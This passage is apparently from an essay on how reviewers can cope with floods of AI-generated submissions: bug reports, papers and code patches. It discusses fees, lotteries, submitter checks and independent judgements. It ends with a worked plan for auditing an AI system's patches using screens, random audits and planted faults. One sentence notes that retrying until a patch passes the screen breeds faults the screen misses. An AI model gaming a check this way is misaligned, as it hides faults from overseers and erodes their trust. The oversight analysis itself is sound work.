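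Curl's experience after ending its bug bounty is at best indirect evidence about the effect of fees, because the project removed a reward rather than adding a fee. Clarke rejected fees for *Clarkesworld*. Fees are also hardest on people with little money, including students and authors in poorer countries, while a company scanning thousands of projects could easily afford them.

A lottery saves time at a later stage, when reviewers choose between candidates of similar quality. Some research funders, including the British Academy and the Swiss National Science Foundation, draw lots among applications they can't separate on merit. Suppose a conference has 100 places left for 250 borderline papers, and discussing each paper would take three hours. Drawing lots saves 750 hours. If the discussions would have produced rankings that correlated 0.3 with quality, the lottery lowers the average quality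 of the chosen papers by 0.29 of the standard deviation among the borderline papers. Since these papers are similar in quality, the loss is probably small.

The NeurIPS experiments support using a lottery near the cutoff, because separate committees often disagreed and many of the disputed papers were borderline. The committees still did better than chance, so the case for a lottery doesn't extend to every paper. Unlike a fee, a lottery gives unknown authors the same chance as famous ones, but it doesn't reduce the number of submissions. An author who enters three borderline papers, each with a 40% chance, has a 78% chance of getting at least one in, so a conference that uses a lottery probably also needs a cap on submissions per author.

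### Making the submitter check first

The people who produce candidates can check them before sending them to others for review. In *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*, Wolf and Cochran (2026) describe a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 private reports for six open-source projects. The details come from a Taiwanese news report, 商傳媒's *開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (2026). A Microsoft model scanned the code, and GitHub's security team removed duplicates. Seven Microsoft researchers then confirmed each flaw by hand and worked out a fix before contacting the maintainers. By 15 November, the projects had fixed 55 of the 99 flaws and released 14 of the fixes.

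The researchers spent about two days on each project. That is about an hour per report if it means two days of one person's time, or nearly seven hours if all seven researchers worked both days. A maintainer of ImageMagick, one of the six projects, said that just reading and understanding a report used to take 30 to 60 minutes. At that speed, reading 99 reports would take 50 to 99 hours, and reading even 2,000 raw findings would take at least 1,000 hours.

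The 56% of flaws fixed in the pilot can't be fairly compared with the 12% of reported flaws that maintainers had patched in Anthropic's November figures, because the reports differed in age and severity and went to different projects. The pilot's six projects had all received grants from a GitHub security fund, so their maintainers may have had more time than most. The pilot also had no comparison group that received unchecked reports, and Microsoft announced a new security model at the same time.

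Fixes still need a maintainer's approval. In August 2026, the security company Trail of Bits listed 2,036 potential bugs across 70 codebases on its *Issues found* dashboard. Projects had merged fixes for 466 of them, and another 213 fixes were waiting.

Under this arrangement the finder does most of the checking, which seems right when the finder is a company like Microsoft. But a student who discovers a real flaw may not know how to fix it, and projects that strictly required a fix would lose that report. They could instead require only a short demonstration of the flaw that a maintainer can run in a few minutes.

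Conferences can help authors check their own papers. STOC offered authors an optional AI review before its 2026 deadline and didn't show the results to the committee. Newcomers without expert colleagues may gain the most from this.

Penalties are harder to apply. ArXiv bans authors for a year if it finds incontrovertible evidence that they didn't check AI-written material, such as references to papers that don't exist. Experts quoted in Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) welcomed the rule but doubted that arXiv could enforce it at scale. Moderators still have to spend time finding the evidence.

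### Keeping judgements separate

Research on herding suggests some simple rules for dividing work among reviewers. Each reviewer should record a score and the reasons for it before seeing anyone else's. The project should then reveal all the reviews together, because the evidence in them is useful. It should also hide download counts, approvals and AI verdicts from people deciding what to read, and reserve some reviews for randomly chosen items that nobody has rated.

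Researchers have tested parts of this advice, though mostly outside the kinds of review that matter here.

| Procedure | Closest test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Independent first votes | ICML 2020, where every reviewer wrote a review before the discussion | The order of speakers had no detectable effect on decisions |
| Hidden scores | Music Lab, which randomly assigned listeners to see download counts or not | Hiding the counts made success more equal and more predictable |
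| No earlier score in an AI judge's prompt | Kapetanovic and colleagues' experiment with random scores | Seven of eight models scored higher without the low earlier score |
| Random attention | Music Lab's random and popularity-sorted lists | Random order went with more equal success, but these were separate experiments |

ICML didn't compare its procedure with one where reviewers saw each other's scores first, so the trial can't show that independent votes prevented herding. None of these experiments tried setting aside readings for unrated items, which is different from Music Lab's random lists.

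The case for random readings is therefore mainly theoretical. Their main use is to measure what the ratings miss. A careful, independent review of an item that everyone has approved could also interrupt an information cascade. Random readings won't rescue many overlooked candidates, since ten a week among 9,900 unrated items give each item about a 0.1% chance of being read.

Independent votes also take more time. Two people who read the same candidate without conferring will sometimes each spend an hour on something that one of them could have rejected alone. The extra time is worthwhile when a mistake would be serious.

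### A hundred readings a week

Consider a team that can read 100 of the 10,000 patches its AI system writes each week. Suppose 20 of the patches could do damage that nobody can undo, such as deleting customers' data. About 100 of the others contain a fault. A sensible division might be:

| Readings | Use |
|---|---|
| 40 | All 20 high-stakes patches, with two readers each |
| 30 | Patches flagged by an automated screen |
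| 30 | Random audits: 25 patches that the screen passed, and 5 with planted faults |

The high-stakes patches come first because sampling can't rule out rare disasters. If two readers each catch 80% of faults and their mistakes are independent, together they catch 96%. The team should identify high-stakes patches by a fixed rule, such as which files they change, rather than by an AI's severity rating, since Claude rated far more security flaws as serious than maintainers did. If more than 20 high-stakes patches arrive in a week, the extra ones should wait.

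Suppose the screen flags 200 of the remaining patches and 50 of those are faulty. If the team reads 30 flagged patches at random, it will find seven or eight faults, while reading 30 of the others would usually find none. The team should not merge the 170 flagged patches it has no time to read. About 128 of them are fine, but the AI system can easily write replacements. The system shouldn't just retry until a patch passes the screen, because that tends to produce patches with faults the screen misses. Reading some of the flagged patches helps the team find and correct the cause of the faults. If people had written the patches, discarding them unread would be less fair, and the team should shift readings from the audits to the flagged patches.

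About 50 faulty patches remain among the 9,780 that the screen passed, a rate of 0.5%. If the rate jumped to 10%, the 25 weekly audits would find at least one fault in the first week 93% of the time. Smaller changes take longer to detect. If the rate stays at 0.5%, there is only a 22% chance that all 300 audits over twelve weeks are clean. The team is more likely to find one or two faults. It could then be 95% confident only that the rate is below 1.6% if it found one, or below 2.1% if it found two.

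The team can use the planted faults to adjust those limits for the faults reviewers miss. If reviewers catch 42 of the 60 faults planted over twelve weeks, they are noticing about 70% of faults, and the team should divide each limit by 0.7. It should remove the planted faults immediately after the reading so that none reaches the product.

The team should also shuffle the flagged, random and planted patches together and not tell reviewers which is which. About 13 of these 60 patches, or roughly one in five, will be faulty, which should reduce reviewers' tendency to miss faults when they are rare. Hiding which patches the screen flagged also keeps reviewers from simply following it.

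Even with these measures, most of the 50 faulty patches that pass the screen each week will be merged. If the team used all 100 readings for random audits of the patches that pass, it would still find only about one fault every two weeks, so it needs to release patches gradually and be able to undo them quickly. When a new model starts writing the patches, audits of the old model's work no longer apply. For the first week, the team could hold back every flagged patch and move the 30 readings meant for flagged patches to the random audit, bringing it to 55. If it found no faults in those 55 readings, it could be 95% confident that fewer than about 5.3% of the new model's patches that pass the screen are faulty.
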